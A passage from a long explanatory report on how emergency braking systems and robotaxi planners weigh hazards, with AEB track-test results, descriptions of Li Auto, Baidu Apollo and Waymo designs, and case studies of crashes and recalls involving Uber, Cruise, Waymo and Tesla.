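| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 4 of 5 | 0.31 to 0.46 s |
| Honda Accord (2024) | 2 of 5 | 0.53 to 0.90 s; never braked in two runs |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 1 of 5 | 0.63 to 0.80 s; never braked in one run |

In every daylight run, the Accord braked when it was 1.01 to 1.05 seconds from impact and never hit the dummy, so its trigger was good enough for this test. At night the car braked later or not at all, which suggests that it had not yet recognised a pedestrian when it should have braked.

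The Tesla began emergency braking very late, 0.4 seconds before the projected impact, yet it usually stopped in time. The test drivers had lifted off the accelerator after the collision warning, about two seconds before the projected impact, so the car had already slowed to around 30 km/h when emergency braking began. The braking time alone therefore doesn't show that Tesla accepts more risk than Toyota, because the two cars slowed down in different ways.

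Reflective clothing can make recognition worse. When AAA dressed the dummy in high-visibility workwear, the Accord failed to brake in all five night runs. Fakti.bg's *ADAC: Some emergency braking systems do not see children* reports on night tests of six other cars by the German motoring club ADAC. All six recognised a child in dark clothing, but only the Mercedes CLA recognised one with reflective clothing and a school backpack. ADAC suspects the fault lies more in the software that classifies road users than in the sensors. A better risk formula would not have helped the cars that failed, because a formula can only weigh hazards that the software has recognised.

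The choice of what triggers braking matters more at junctions. In AAA's latest tests, four cars from model year 2026 avoided every collision in a standard left-turn test, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Finds Intersection AEB Handles Left Turns, but Three of Four Vehicles* (2026). When another vehicle turned into their path, only the Tesla Model Y avoided it. The Hyundai Tucson also failed to respond when its driver turned left without indicating. Its software most likely treats the indicator as the sign that the driver means to turn. That would be a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it would leave drivers unprotected when they forget to indicate.

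Automatic emergency braking prevents many crashes. A data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, found 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes among cars that had it (NHTSA, *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*). The benefit was larger in newer model years. It was much smaller for pedestrians, cyclists and other people not in motor vehicles, with a 9% reduction in frontal crashes, according to *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* from MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the partnership. An earlier study, which the insurers' research institute IIHS described in *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall but no difference at night on roads without streetlights.

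The partnership's later report, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (PARTS, 2026), compared 495,253 crashes in which a car ran into the one ahead, to find the conditions in which emergency braking helps least. Cars with emergency braking made up an unusually large share of those crashes on curves and on wintry surfaces. A system that brakes only within a fixed time of impact, regardless of grip, would have this effect. On ice that allows braking at only 2 m/s², a car that starts to brake one second before impact can stop in time only from 14 km/h or less.

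But the analysts couldn't tell whether the system was switched on in any of these crashes, and they present the pattern as an association that needs more research. The ice itself could also explain the pattern. No system can do much on ice once the car is close to a collision, so even one that measured grip perfectly might show a smaller benefit there.

A tougher US standard would require braking that prevents crashes at up to 62 mph. To stop from that speed at 9 m/s², a car must start braking about 1.5 seconds before it would reach a stationary obstacle, when the driver may still be about to steer around it. Carmakers therefore have to make the systems act earlier without braking unnecessarily. The standard was due to take effect in September 2029. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* reports that the regulator is moving the date to September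 2031 because the technology has improved more slowly than it expected, although ClubAlfa says only that NHTSA wants to delay it. Land Line also reports 18 complaints about lorries that braked with no obstacle in the road, some of which stopped completely in a traffic lane.

### A learned trigger in production

At least one manufacturer, the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, has already gone beyond fixed rules. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data*, describe a neural network that the company has put into hundreds of thousands of cars. They believe it is the first learned emergency braking model in mass production. If they are right, every earlier mass-produced system used hand-written rules to decide when to brake, which strongly supports the premise for older cars.

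Li Auto's network receives the recent positions, speeds, accelerations and headings of the car and the road users around it, over 60 frames. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the car brakes if the number exceeds a threshold. Li Auto trained it using a small set of human-labelled recordings and up to a billion unlabelled ones. A "teacher" network predicted labels for the unlabelled recordings, a check based on the physics of motion removed physically implausible labels, and the network that goes into the cars learned from the rest.

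The network is more flexible than a time limit because it can use how a situation has developed and the movements of several road users at once. It learns to reproduce people's judgements about when to brake, and Wang and colleagues note that those people had different tolerances for risk. The training they describe doesn't tie the output to the probability of a collision or explicitly account for severity, so the output isn't an estimate of risk as section 1 defined it. The inputs they list don't include the road surface either.

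Wang and colleagues report that over more than a billion kilometres, cars with the new system drove 35% further without an accident than cars with Li Auto's rule-only system. They also report more than 100 correct activations for every false one. Both results are impressive, but all the researchers work for Li Auto. The second result is hard to compare with other manufacturers' figures because the industry has no agreed definition of a false activation. Betschinske and Peters identify three definitions in the literature, which count an intervention as necessary if the driver would have expected it, if the situation was objectively dangerous, or only if a crash would otherwise have happened.

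### What Baidu's public code does

An emergency braking system only has to decide whether to brake, but an automated driving system has to choose a whole path and speed, so it has to weigh hazards against each other and against making progress. The most detailed public account of how a company has done this comes from Baidu, which has published the code of its Apollo driving platform. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) explains the planner, which Baidu had been using in dozens of vehicles since September 2017 and had tested over about 68,000 km of automated driving in cities.

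The planner starts with the path. It scatters rows of points across the road for at least 200 metres or eight seconds ahead, joins them with smooth curves, and gives each curve a cost. The path with the lowest total wins. Sharp bends add to the cost, and so does straying from the centre of the lane. Obstacles add to it according to their distance from the car:

- beyond an outer distance, an obstacle costs nothing
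- between the outer and inner distances, the cost rises as the gap shrinks
- inside the inner distance, the planner adds a very large collision cost, which in practice rules the path out

Developers set the distances and weights by hand, and a small change can have a large effect. In an invented example that ignores the penalty for bends, a car in the centre of its lane would pass an obstacle with 0.8 metres to spare. Moving x metres away from the centre adds a penalty of x², and the obstacle adds a penalty of 1 for every metre by which the gap falls short of 2 metres. The total penalty is lowest when the car moves over by 0.5 metres, leaving a gap of 1.3 metres. If the developers double the obstacle's weight, the car moves over by 1 metre, leaving a gap of 1.8 metres. Neither gap is based on an estimate of how likely the obstacle is to move or how much harm a collision would do.

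Once the planner has a path, it chooses a speed using a graph of distance along the path against time, on which a steeper line means a faster car. If the prediction software forecasts that another road user will cross the path, the planner blocks out the times and distances at which that road user would be in the car's way.

For example, a van might block the stretch from 38 to 44 metres ahead between 2 and 4 seconds from now. A car that continued at 10 m/s would enter the blocked region after 3.8 seconds. The car can go below the region by staying short of 38 metres until the van has gone, which requires an average speed of less than 9.5 m/s. Going above the region means getting past 44 metres within 2 seconds, which requires an average of 22 m/s and would break the speed limit in a city, so the planner yields.

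It finds this rough solution by adding up costs again, this time for departing from the desired speed, accelerating, changing the acceleration abruptly, and getting close to obstacles. A final step smooths the line and turns the blocked regions into limits that the line may not cross, which has the same effect as an infinite cost. Apollo's *QP-Spline-ST-Speed Optimizer* describes a version in which obstacles enter this final step only as limits, and the costs cover only smoothness and how closely the car follows the speed profiles for cruising and for following traffic.

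The planner is more sophisticated than a time-to-collision trigger. It considers many obstacles together, looks several seconds ahead, and can revise its path after changing its speed. Fan and colleagues designed it partly to replace Baidu's earlier planners, which decided in advance what to do about each obstacle and got stuck when those decisions conflicted.

But the costs Fan and colleagues describe depend on distance, not on probability multiplied by severity. A bin and a child at the same distance would have the same cost unless the developers had given them different settings. Fan and colleagues do say that the outer distance can vary with the situation. Uncertain predictions are a bigger problem. If a pedestrian at the kerb has a 10% chance of stepping out, the planner's graph can't show a region as 10% blocked. The prediction software has to supply either a path that enters the road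 or one that doesn't, and the planner treats that path as certain.

Two other public codebases use the formulas from section 2 more directly. Autoware, an open-source automated driving system maintained by an international foundation, has included a module for following other vehicles that calculates the gap with a version of the RSS formula. openpilot, the driver assistance software of the American company comma.ai, calculates the gap by adding a fixed 6 metres, the distance the car covers during a set headway, and the difference between the two vehicles' stopping distances under gentle braking. In the code that comma.ai published in 2025, the standard headway was 1.45 seconds, and the driver could choose 1.25 or 1.75 instead. With the standard headway, a car following another at a steady 30 m/s would aim to stay 49.5 metres behind. openpilot also has an experimental mode in which a neural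 network influences the speed.

Public code is the best evidence of how a planner weighs hazards, because anyone can read the costs it assigns. However, commercial versions can differ from the public code, and Fan and colleagues' account is eight years old and covers a few dozen test vehicles. This evidence shows that Baidu, a leading company, built a planner around distances and hand-set costs. It doesn't show whether Baidu's robotaxis still work this way.

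### What the companies describe

Waymo has published more than most companies about the design of its current system, which looks very different from Apollo's. In December 2025, Waymo described a large model with a fast component and a slow one. The fast component merges the sensor data and identifies objects quickly enough for the car to react to them. The slow component is a vision-language model based on Google's Gemini, which interprets unusual scenes. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. The lane is safe to use if judged by distance alone, but the slow component can signal that the car should take another route or turn around.

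Both components feed a third part of the model, which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. This matters for the premise because a planner like the one Fan and colleagues describe cannot use the information that something is on fire unless a developer has written a rule for fires. According to Waymo's account of August 2026, the slow component gives the rest of the system "hints" and is too slow to control the car in real time. It could help with a fire that is visible from far away, but would be of little help when a child runs into the road.

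Waymo's training method gives some idea of where its model's priorities come from. The driver, a simulator that creates traffic for training, and a critic that grades the driving all use the same underlying model. In simulation, the driver receives rewards and penalties. The critic flags poor driving in recordings from real roads, and Waymo generates better alternatives for the driver to learn from, then tests the result in simulation before release. The trade-off between, say, a small risk to a cyclist and a long delay for the passenger therefore probably emerges from training rather than from a number an engineer set in the planner. It depends on the rewards, the examples and the critic's grading criteria, all of which people at Waymo chose.

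The layer that checks each proposed path before the car follows it may be more traditional. In its August account, Waymo says this layer tests paths against traffic law and hard constraints based on physics, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. A rule like RSS would fit that description. But Waymo also calls the layer AI-based and says it draws on reinforcement learning, so it evidently contains more than a few formulas. This layer could still use simple estimates, since their omissions matter less here (see section 2), even if the planner doesn't use any.

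These accounts are good evidence of the architecture, since they are specific and Waymo would have little reason to invent it. But they are poor evidence of how well the system weighs hazards, because Waymo wrote them to promote its approach and left out the numbers needed to check this. Neither account gives the penalty for a collision compared with the penalty for blocking a street, or says how the collision penalty varies with the likely injury. They also omit the limits that the checking layer enforces, how often it rejects a path, and what the car does next.

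Other developers' descriptions leave similar gaps. Mobileye published the RSS formulas, but a formula for a safe distance doesn't show how its planner chooses among several safe paths. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has described a separate collision-avoidance system that checks the main planner's output, much as Waymo's layer does. In 2022, Tesla engineers presented a planner that scored possible paths by checking for collisions and estimating comfort, the chance that a human driver would intervene, and how humanlike the driving looked. That description was fairly detailed, but Tesla has since moved to an end-to-end model.

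Wayve also uses end-to-end models, which may have no separate weights for each hazard to publish. The developers could still publish the rewards they used in training, or the model's choices in a standard set of dilemmas. None of the descriptions here includes the weights a current commercial system gives to competing hazards, or test results from which an outsider could work them out.

### How far the premise holds

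Emergency braking systems largely judge hazards by simple rules, such as time limits. Researchers have documented the time limits in an early commercial system, Li Auto's engineers describe the rules that their network improved on, and the timing of braking in thousands of track tests fits a simple time limit. This evidence covers most of the cars on the road that judge risk at all. It is weak evidence about robotaxis, which have no driver to handle the hazards that emergency braking leaves out because it acts late and rarely.

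Less is documented about automated driving systems. Baidu's 2018 planner used distances and hand-set costs, and Autoware has used an RSS-style gap. It is reasonable to guess that other companies' planners of that period were similar, since they faced the same limits on computing time. The guess is much less reliable for the robotaxis of 2026. Waymo's descriptions of its main planner contradict it, and Tesla's and Wayve's move to end-to-end models makes it doubtful for their systems too.

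A learned planner can weigh hazards subtly but still badly, for instance because its training rewarded progress too much or included too few examples of children. Section 7 covers whether learned driving models assess risk at all.

Nobody outside the companies knows how a current robotaxi ranks two hazards when it can't avoid both, whether it represents severity separately from probability, or how much delay it will accept to avoid a small risk. The cars' behaviour offers some clues, and the closest thing to a public record of these priorities is the recall reports examined in section 5, which sometimes describe a car that detected a hazard and drove on.

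## How have driving systems failed to recognise or predict a hazard?

Crash investigations can reveal more than company descriptions about how a driving system assessed a hazard, because investigators can obtain the vehicle's logs. Some logs record, at each moment before a crash, how the software classified a pedestrian and where it predicted she would go. US recall reports are less detailed but more numerous. A company must file one when it concludes that its product has a safety defect. Robotaxi companies usually fix the defect with a software update, often before filing. Because companies write the reports themselves, the reports are more reliable about what the vehicle did than about how rare or unavoidable the failure was.

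In most of the cases below, the software missed a hazard or wrongly predicted how it would move. Section 5 covers the recalls over school buses, floods and work zones, which followed cases where robotaxis detected a hazard but kept driving.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

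The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. Under the software's own limits on braking, the car could have stopped in about 40 metres. But the software kept changing its mind about what she was:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Stationary |
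| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

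The software based each prediction on the object's past positions and a goal assigned by label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the way.

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, leaving only one, which gives no direction of travel. If the new label lasted long enough for a direction to emerge, the software used the goal instead and predicted that she would travel along the lane. It never predicted that she would cross. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for an object that it kept classifying as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalkers.

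The simplest method in section 2, which extends an object's current speed and direction in a straight line, would probably have done better than Uber's software, because the woman's recorded positions led across the car's lane. The software also used knowledge of how each type of road user behaves, but here that knowledge led it to predict the wrong path.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, but it delayed its response by one second. Uber had added this delay, called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over if the danger was real, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software calculated that it could not prevent the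 crash within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. It was designed not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

The delay was a serious mistake, but a rough calculation suggests that removing it would have achieved little. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Uber capped the braking at 7 m/s² and limited its build-up to 5 m/s² per second, so the car would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Even if it had started braking immediately, it would have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s² per second, which, with immediate braking, would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

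NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes several other changes Uber made. The software now kept an object's past positions when its label changed. Uber removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash, and left Volvo's own emergency braking on while Uber's system was driving, which it had not done before. When Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash, the software identified the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. That is a large improvement, but Uber already knew what the software had to get right in this test.

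The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Test software can be expected to have failures like the changing labels, so test vehicles need an attentive operator and backup systems.

### Cruise's left turn and the articulated bus, 2022 and 2023

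Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed, ran robotaxis in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. On 3 June 2022, one of them was turning left across oncoming traffic when a car approached in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that the car would turn right, into the robotaxi's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a frontal collision. The other car instead left its lane, went straight on and hit the right rear of the robotaxi. NBC San Diego reported minor injuries.

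The software had relied on the lane markings, but the car's speed was a reason to doubt that it would turn. A car whose tyres can provide 8 m/s² of sideways grip can take a corner with a radius of 10 metres at about 20 mph at most. The driver would have had to halve the car's speed before turning.

Cruise argued that the system had to choose between two risks and picked the one less likely to end in a serious collision. Cruise may have been right. Suppose, on the scale from section 1, that a frontal collision has a severity of 80 and a blow to the rear has a severity of 20. The robotaxi suffers the frontal collision if it keeps going and the other car turns, and the blow to the rear if it stops and the other car goes straight. Stopping then has the lower expected harm whenever the chance of a turn is above 20%, so it could have been the right choice even if the system expected the other car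 to go straight. Cruise didn't publish the probabilities, so outsiders can't tell whether the software weighed the two outcomes this way or treated the turn as certain.

Cruise stopped its robotaxis from making such left turns and shrank the area in which they drove. On 6 July it released software with better predictions, then gradually brought the turns back. Cruise said the new software would have chosen a path that avoided the crash. It added that this was the only such crash in 123,560 left turns across traffic, and that the police had put most of the blame on the other driver. But the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower than one crash suggests, and drivers who speed in the wrong lane are a normal part of city traffic. Cruise explains in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) that it filed the recall at the suggestion of the regulator, NHTSA, so the public might never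 have had this account without NHTSA.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), an articulated city bus pulled out from a stop in front of a Cruise robotaxi on 23 March 2023. The robotaxi's software detected both sections of the bus, but the rear section then blocked its view of the front one. The software predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. When the bus slowed down, the robotaxi braked too late and ran into it at about 10 mph, a speed The Robot Report attributes to Cruise.

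The rear of the bus was directly ahead of the robotaxi, so its distance and closing speed would have been enough to reveal the danger. The software gave more weight to an assumption about something hidden from its sensors than to their measurements.

It is usually a good idea to keep track of a hidden object, such as a child who has walked behind a van, but the estimate of its position should become less certain the longer it stays hidden. If the front of a bus was moving at 5 m/s when it disappeared from view, two seconds later it might have travelled 10 metres, or it might have braked at 3 m/s² and stopped after about 4 metres. A planner that allowed for both possibilities would have left more room.

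Cruise updated all 300 affected vehicles two days after the crash. A software release on 12 January had introduced the fault, so the miles Cruise's cars had driven before then provided no evidence about it.

### The pedestrian Cruise's robotaxi dragged, 2023

Cruise's worst crash involved several failures in a row. Cruise commissioned an outside investigation, and Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from its reports. On the night of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi and a Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco while a pedestrian crossed the far side of the junction against the signal. The times are relative to the moment when the robotaxi hit her:

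- 7.9 seconds before: she enters the crosswalk. While she crosses the robotaxi's lane, it accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph.
- 4.7 seconds before: she stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way.
- 2.9 seconds before: the Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph.
- 2.0 seconds before: the robotaxi's software stops tracking her, and from then on it detects her only intermittently.
- 0.78 seconds before: she enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead of it. The robotaxi is doing 18.4 mph.
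- 0.25 seconds before: the software commands braking and steering.
- Impact: the robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her.
- 1.8 seconds after: the robotaxi stops, then almost immediately starts to pull over. It drags her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph.

A robotaxi sped up while a pedestrian was in its lane because it predicted that she would leave the lane before it reached her. The prediction was correct, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

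The software then made a more important mistake. At 4.8 seconds before impact, the paths it had predicted for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision, but it didn't consider that they might hit each other. Most of the measures in section 2 have the same limitation. They compare the car with one other road user at a time, so they can't predict when a collision between two others in the next lane will throw a person or a vehicle into the car's path.

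The robotaxi still had a chance to avoid the pedestrian when she entered its lane. A hard stop from 18.4 mph takes about 4 metres, which left the system a little under 0.3 seconds to respond. The system took about half a second. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the car "braked aggressively" before contact, but the data Koopman reproduces show that it had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her and braked hard only afterwards.

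After the impact, the woman was so close to the front of the car that its bodywork largely hid her from the lidar. The software wrongly recorded a side impact, for which its programmed response was to pull out of traffic. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists two other errors that the engineering consultancy Exponent found, in locating the woman and in locating the car itself. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped only because a wheel was slipping against her body, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

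Cruise staff called it unrealistic to expect the software to track a pedestrian through a collision like this one. Koopman replies that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved. Both points are reasonable, and many human drivers might have hit her too. The robotaxi's movement after the impact is much harder to defend, because an attentive driver who had just felt an impact would have stopped and looked. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that after hitting a pedestrian, a robotaxi should wait for a remote worker's confirmation before it moves again.

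Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay where it was after such a collision. It estimated that, without this change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would have one every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

The recall did not address the robotaxi's failure to anticipate the first collision. NHTSA was already investigating whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians, and it examined 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. It closed the inquiry in January 2025 without ruling on that question. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025) attributes the closure to the recall and the end of Cruise's operations.

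### Waymo's towed pickup and thin barriers, 2022 to 2024

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was driving along the central turning lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The pickup stuck out into the next lane, where a Waymo robotaxi came up from behind and hit it. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt, and both robotaxis were going only slightly faster than the pickup, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

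Waymo attributes the crashes to a wrong prediction of how the pickup would move, but doesn't say what the software predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing in behind the tow truck, as a trailer normally does, and clear the lane, or that it would move in the direction it was facing. Both assumptions work for nearly all vehicles but fail for one that a truck is dragging backwards and sideways.

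The second crash shows a risk specific to fleets. When a human driver misjudges an unusual sight, the next driver may well judge it correctly, but Waymo's cars ran the same software, so each would probably have made the same mistake. Shared software also means one correction fixes every car. Waymo began installing an update nine days after the crashes, and all 444 affected vehicles had it by 12 January 2024.

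Waymo's problem with chains and gates took much longer to fix. Between December 2022 and December 2024, its robotaxis had 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. NHTSA cited seven of them in a request for information in May 2024, and Waymo later told the agency about nine more. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the system detected or responded to the barriers, so in some cases the car may have detected the barrier and still hit it.

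A chain is hard for lidar to detect. If a lidar's beams are 0.1 degrees apart, they are about 5 centimetres apart at a distance of 30 metres, so most of them can pass above or below a chain 1 centimetre thick. The few that hit it return a handful of points in mid-air, which could also come from rain or a leaf. Software that filters out such points to prevent false alarms could easily filter out the chain as well. Waymo doesn't say whether this happened.

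Waymo released its main correction on 7 November 2024, nearly two years after the first of these collisions, and all 1,212 affected vehicles had it by 26 December. According to Waymo, it "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but the filing gives no collision rate from before or after the change. The problem with barriers may have taken so much longer to correct than the one with the pickup because barriers come in many shapes and materials, while the pickup was a single odd arrangement of vehicles.

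### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

In all the cases so far, the sensors were working. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, concerns what happens when the cameras' view is degraded and the software doesn't detect it. Despite its name, FSD is a driver assistance system.

Tesla began to remove radar from its cars in mid-2021 and relied on cameras alone. It introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and warn the driver. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian.

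On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with six more incidents under review. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software either didn't detect that glare, dust or similar conditions had impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of the same kind, and in each one FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

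An impaired camera is dangerous because a blank view can look like an empty road. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a vehicle is stopped ahead, and that in clear weather the cameras detect such a vehicle 99.9% of the time. If they detect nothing, the chance that a vehicle is there falls to about 1 in 9,000. If glare reduces the detection rate to 60% and the cameras detect nothing, the chance is still about 1 in 23. A system that doesn't notice the glare will treat the second case like the first and keep its speed.

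An accurate warning also has to come early enough for the driver to stop. A driver travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs the warning at least 3.4 seconds before the car would otherwise hit a stationary vehicle.

Tesla began to develop an update to the monitoring software on 28 June 2024, the day after it told NHTSA about a fatal crash that happened in November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, so it is at best a partial fix. NHTSA's document doesn't include how far the cars drove in such conditions, so we can't calculate a crash rate from it. NHTSA also thinks Tesla may have missed some crashes, because limitations in Tesla's data kept it from identifying them consistently.

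On 2 July 2026, NHTSA then sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a long list of questions with answers due by 12 August. The regulator asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It requests all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a system that uses only cameras. It also asks for tests of "direct photon counting", a technique that a Tesla representative mentioned to investors in 2025, and asks whether the technique would have helped in each crash. It lists public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk, including one that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether they are accurate. NHTSA had not yet decided whether the cars had a defect.

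### Braking with nothing ahead

The opposite error is to react to a hazard that isn't there. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating complaints that Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y slowed suddenly while adaptive cruise control or a more advanced assistance feature was on. By the time the inquiry closed on 29 June 2026, it covered 695,000 cars from model years 2021 and 2022, and there were reports on about 25,900 of them, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026).

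Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at motorway speeds, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Many were driving in sunshine with shadows on the road. This suggests that the software sometimes mistook a shadow for an obstacle, although NHTSA doesn't give a definite cause. It notes that some of the pattern in Tesla's data matched the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Shadows don't affect radar, so a car with both sensors could have checked one against the other. But radar also gives false alarms, for example from metal bridges and signs.

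NHTSA found no collisions, and drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. It closed the inquiry because the demonstrated danger was low and reports had become rare, with 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. In February and March 2022, Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem. NHTSA says closing the inquiry doesn't mean it found no defect.

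The danger of such braking depends on how closely another vehicle is following. Suppose a car doing 30 m/s loses 15 mph in two seconds. A driver 30 metres behind who did nothing would take about 5.5 seconds to run into it, but a driver 10 metres behind would take only 2.5. The reported range covers everything from gentle braking at 1.5 m/s² (10 mph in three seconds) to full emergency braking at almost 9 m/s² (20 mph in one second). In 2024, Cruise recalled its software over unexpected braking when other road users were following closely, and changed the perception, prediction and planning software to correct it.

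A measure against false alarms can make a system slower to react to a real hazard, as Uber's one-second delay did. Unexpected braking in Teslas has declined. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla which changes it made to prevent needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the system miss more real hazards.

### The assumption behind each failure

Where the companies did not explain the error, the table gives the most likely assumption and marks it as probable.

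| Case | Assumption that broke | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | An object with a new label has no past, and anything in a lane travels along it | Kept past positions, removed the braking delay and allowed hard braking to reduce severity |
| Cruise, left turn, 2022 | A car in a right-turn lane will turn right | Improved prediction |
| Cruise, articulated bus, 2023 | The hidden front of a bus keeps moving and the rear follows | Corrected the prediction of articulated vehicles |
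| Cruise, dragged pedestrian, 2023 | Other road users won't collide with each other, and it is safe to pull over after an apparent side impact | Car stays put after such a collision; the recall did not cover the missed prediction |
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | A towed vehicle follows the truck, or moves the way it faces (probable) | Software update within weeks |
| Waymo, chains and gates, 2022–2024 | A few faint sensor readings are not an obstacle (probable, for barriers the car failed to detect) | Series of updates over many months |
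| Tesla, low visibility | The software will notice when the cameras can't see | Update that might have affected three of nine crashes |
| Tesla, unexpected braking | A dark shape on the road is an obstacle (probable) | Software updates in 2022 |

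## Why have robotaxis detected a hazard and driven on?

Between December 2025 and June 2026, Waymo filed three recalls over robotaxis that had driven past stopped school buses, into flood water and into freeway work zones. In at least some of these cases, the software had recognised the hazard, but the car drove on because the software gave more weight to something else. The filings are short, and Waymo left the space for a "description of the cause" blank on all three forms, but its description of each defect includes some information about causes.

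### Moving off to get out of the bus's way

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a sign that swings out from the side of the bus) extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the robotaxi stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side.

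Waymo explains this kind of behaviour in its filing for a recall of 3,067 vehicles, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the way.

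A change in prediction can cause this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the penalty for passing a stop arm is 4, and the penalty for blocking a priority vehicle is 10 multiplied by the estimated chance that the car is blocking one. If the software estimates a 10% chance that the car is blocking the bus, the penalty is 1 for waiting and 4 for going, so the car waits. If new prediction software raises the estimate to 60%, the penalty for waiting becomes 6 and the car goes. The penalties were badly set all along, because delaying a bus is never as bad as driving past children who are getting off it, but the mistake didn't change what the car did while the estimate was low.

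Waymo hasn't said whether its planner uses penalties like these. But its account fits the pattern, because the features for not blocking other vehicles were already in the software and the behaviour appeared only with the August release. Waymo would also have reason to want such features. Baron recalls in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that San Francisco's emergency officials were angry when robotaxis repeatedly blocked their vehicles.

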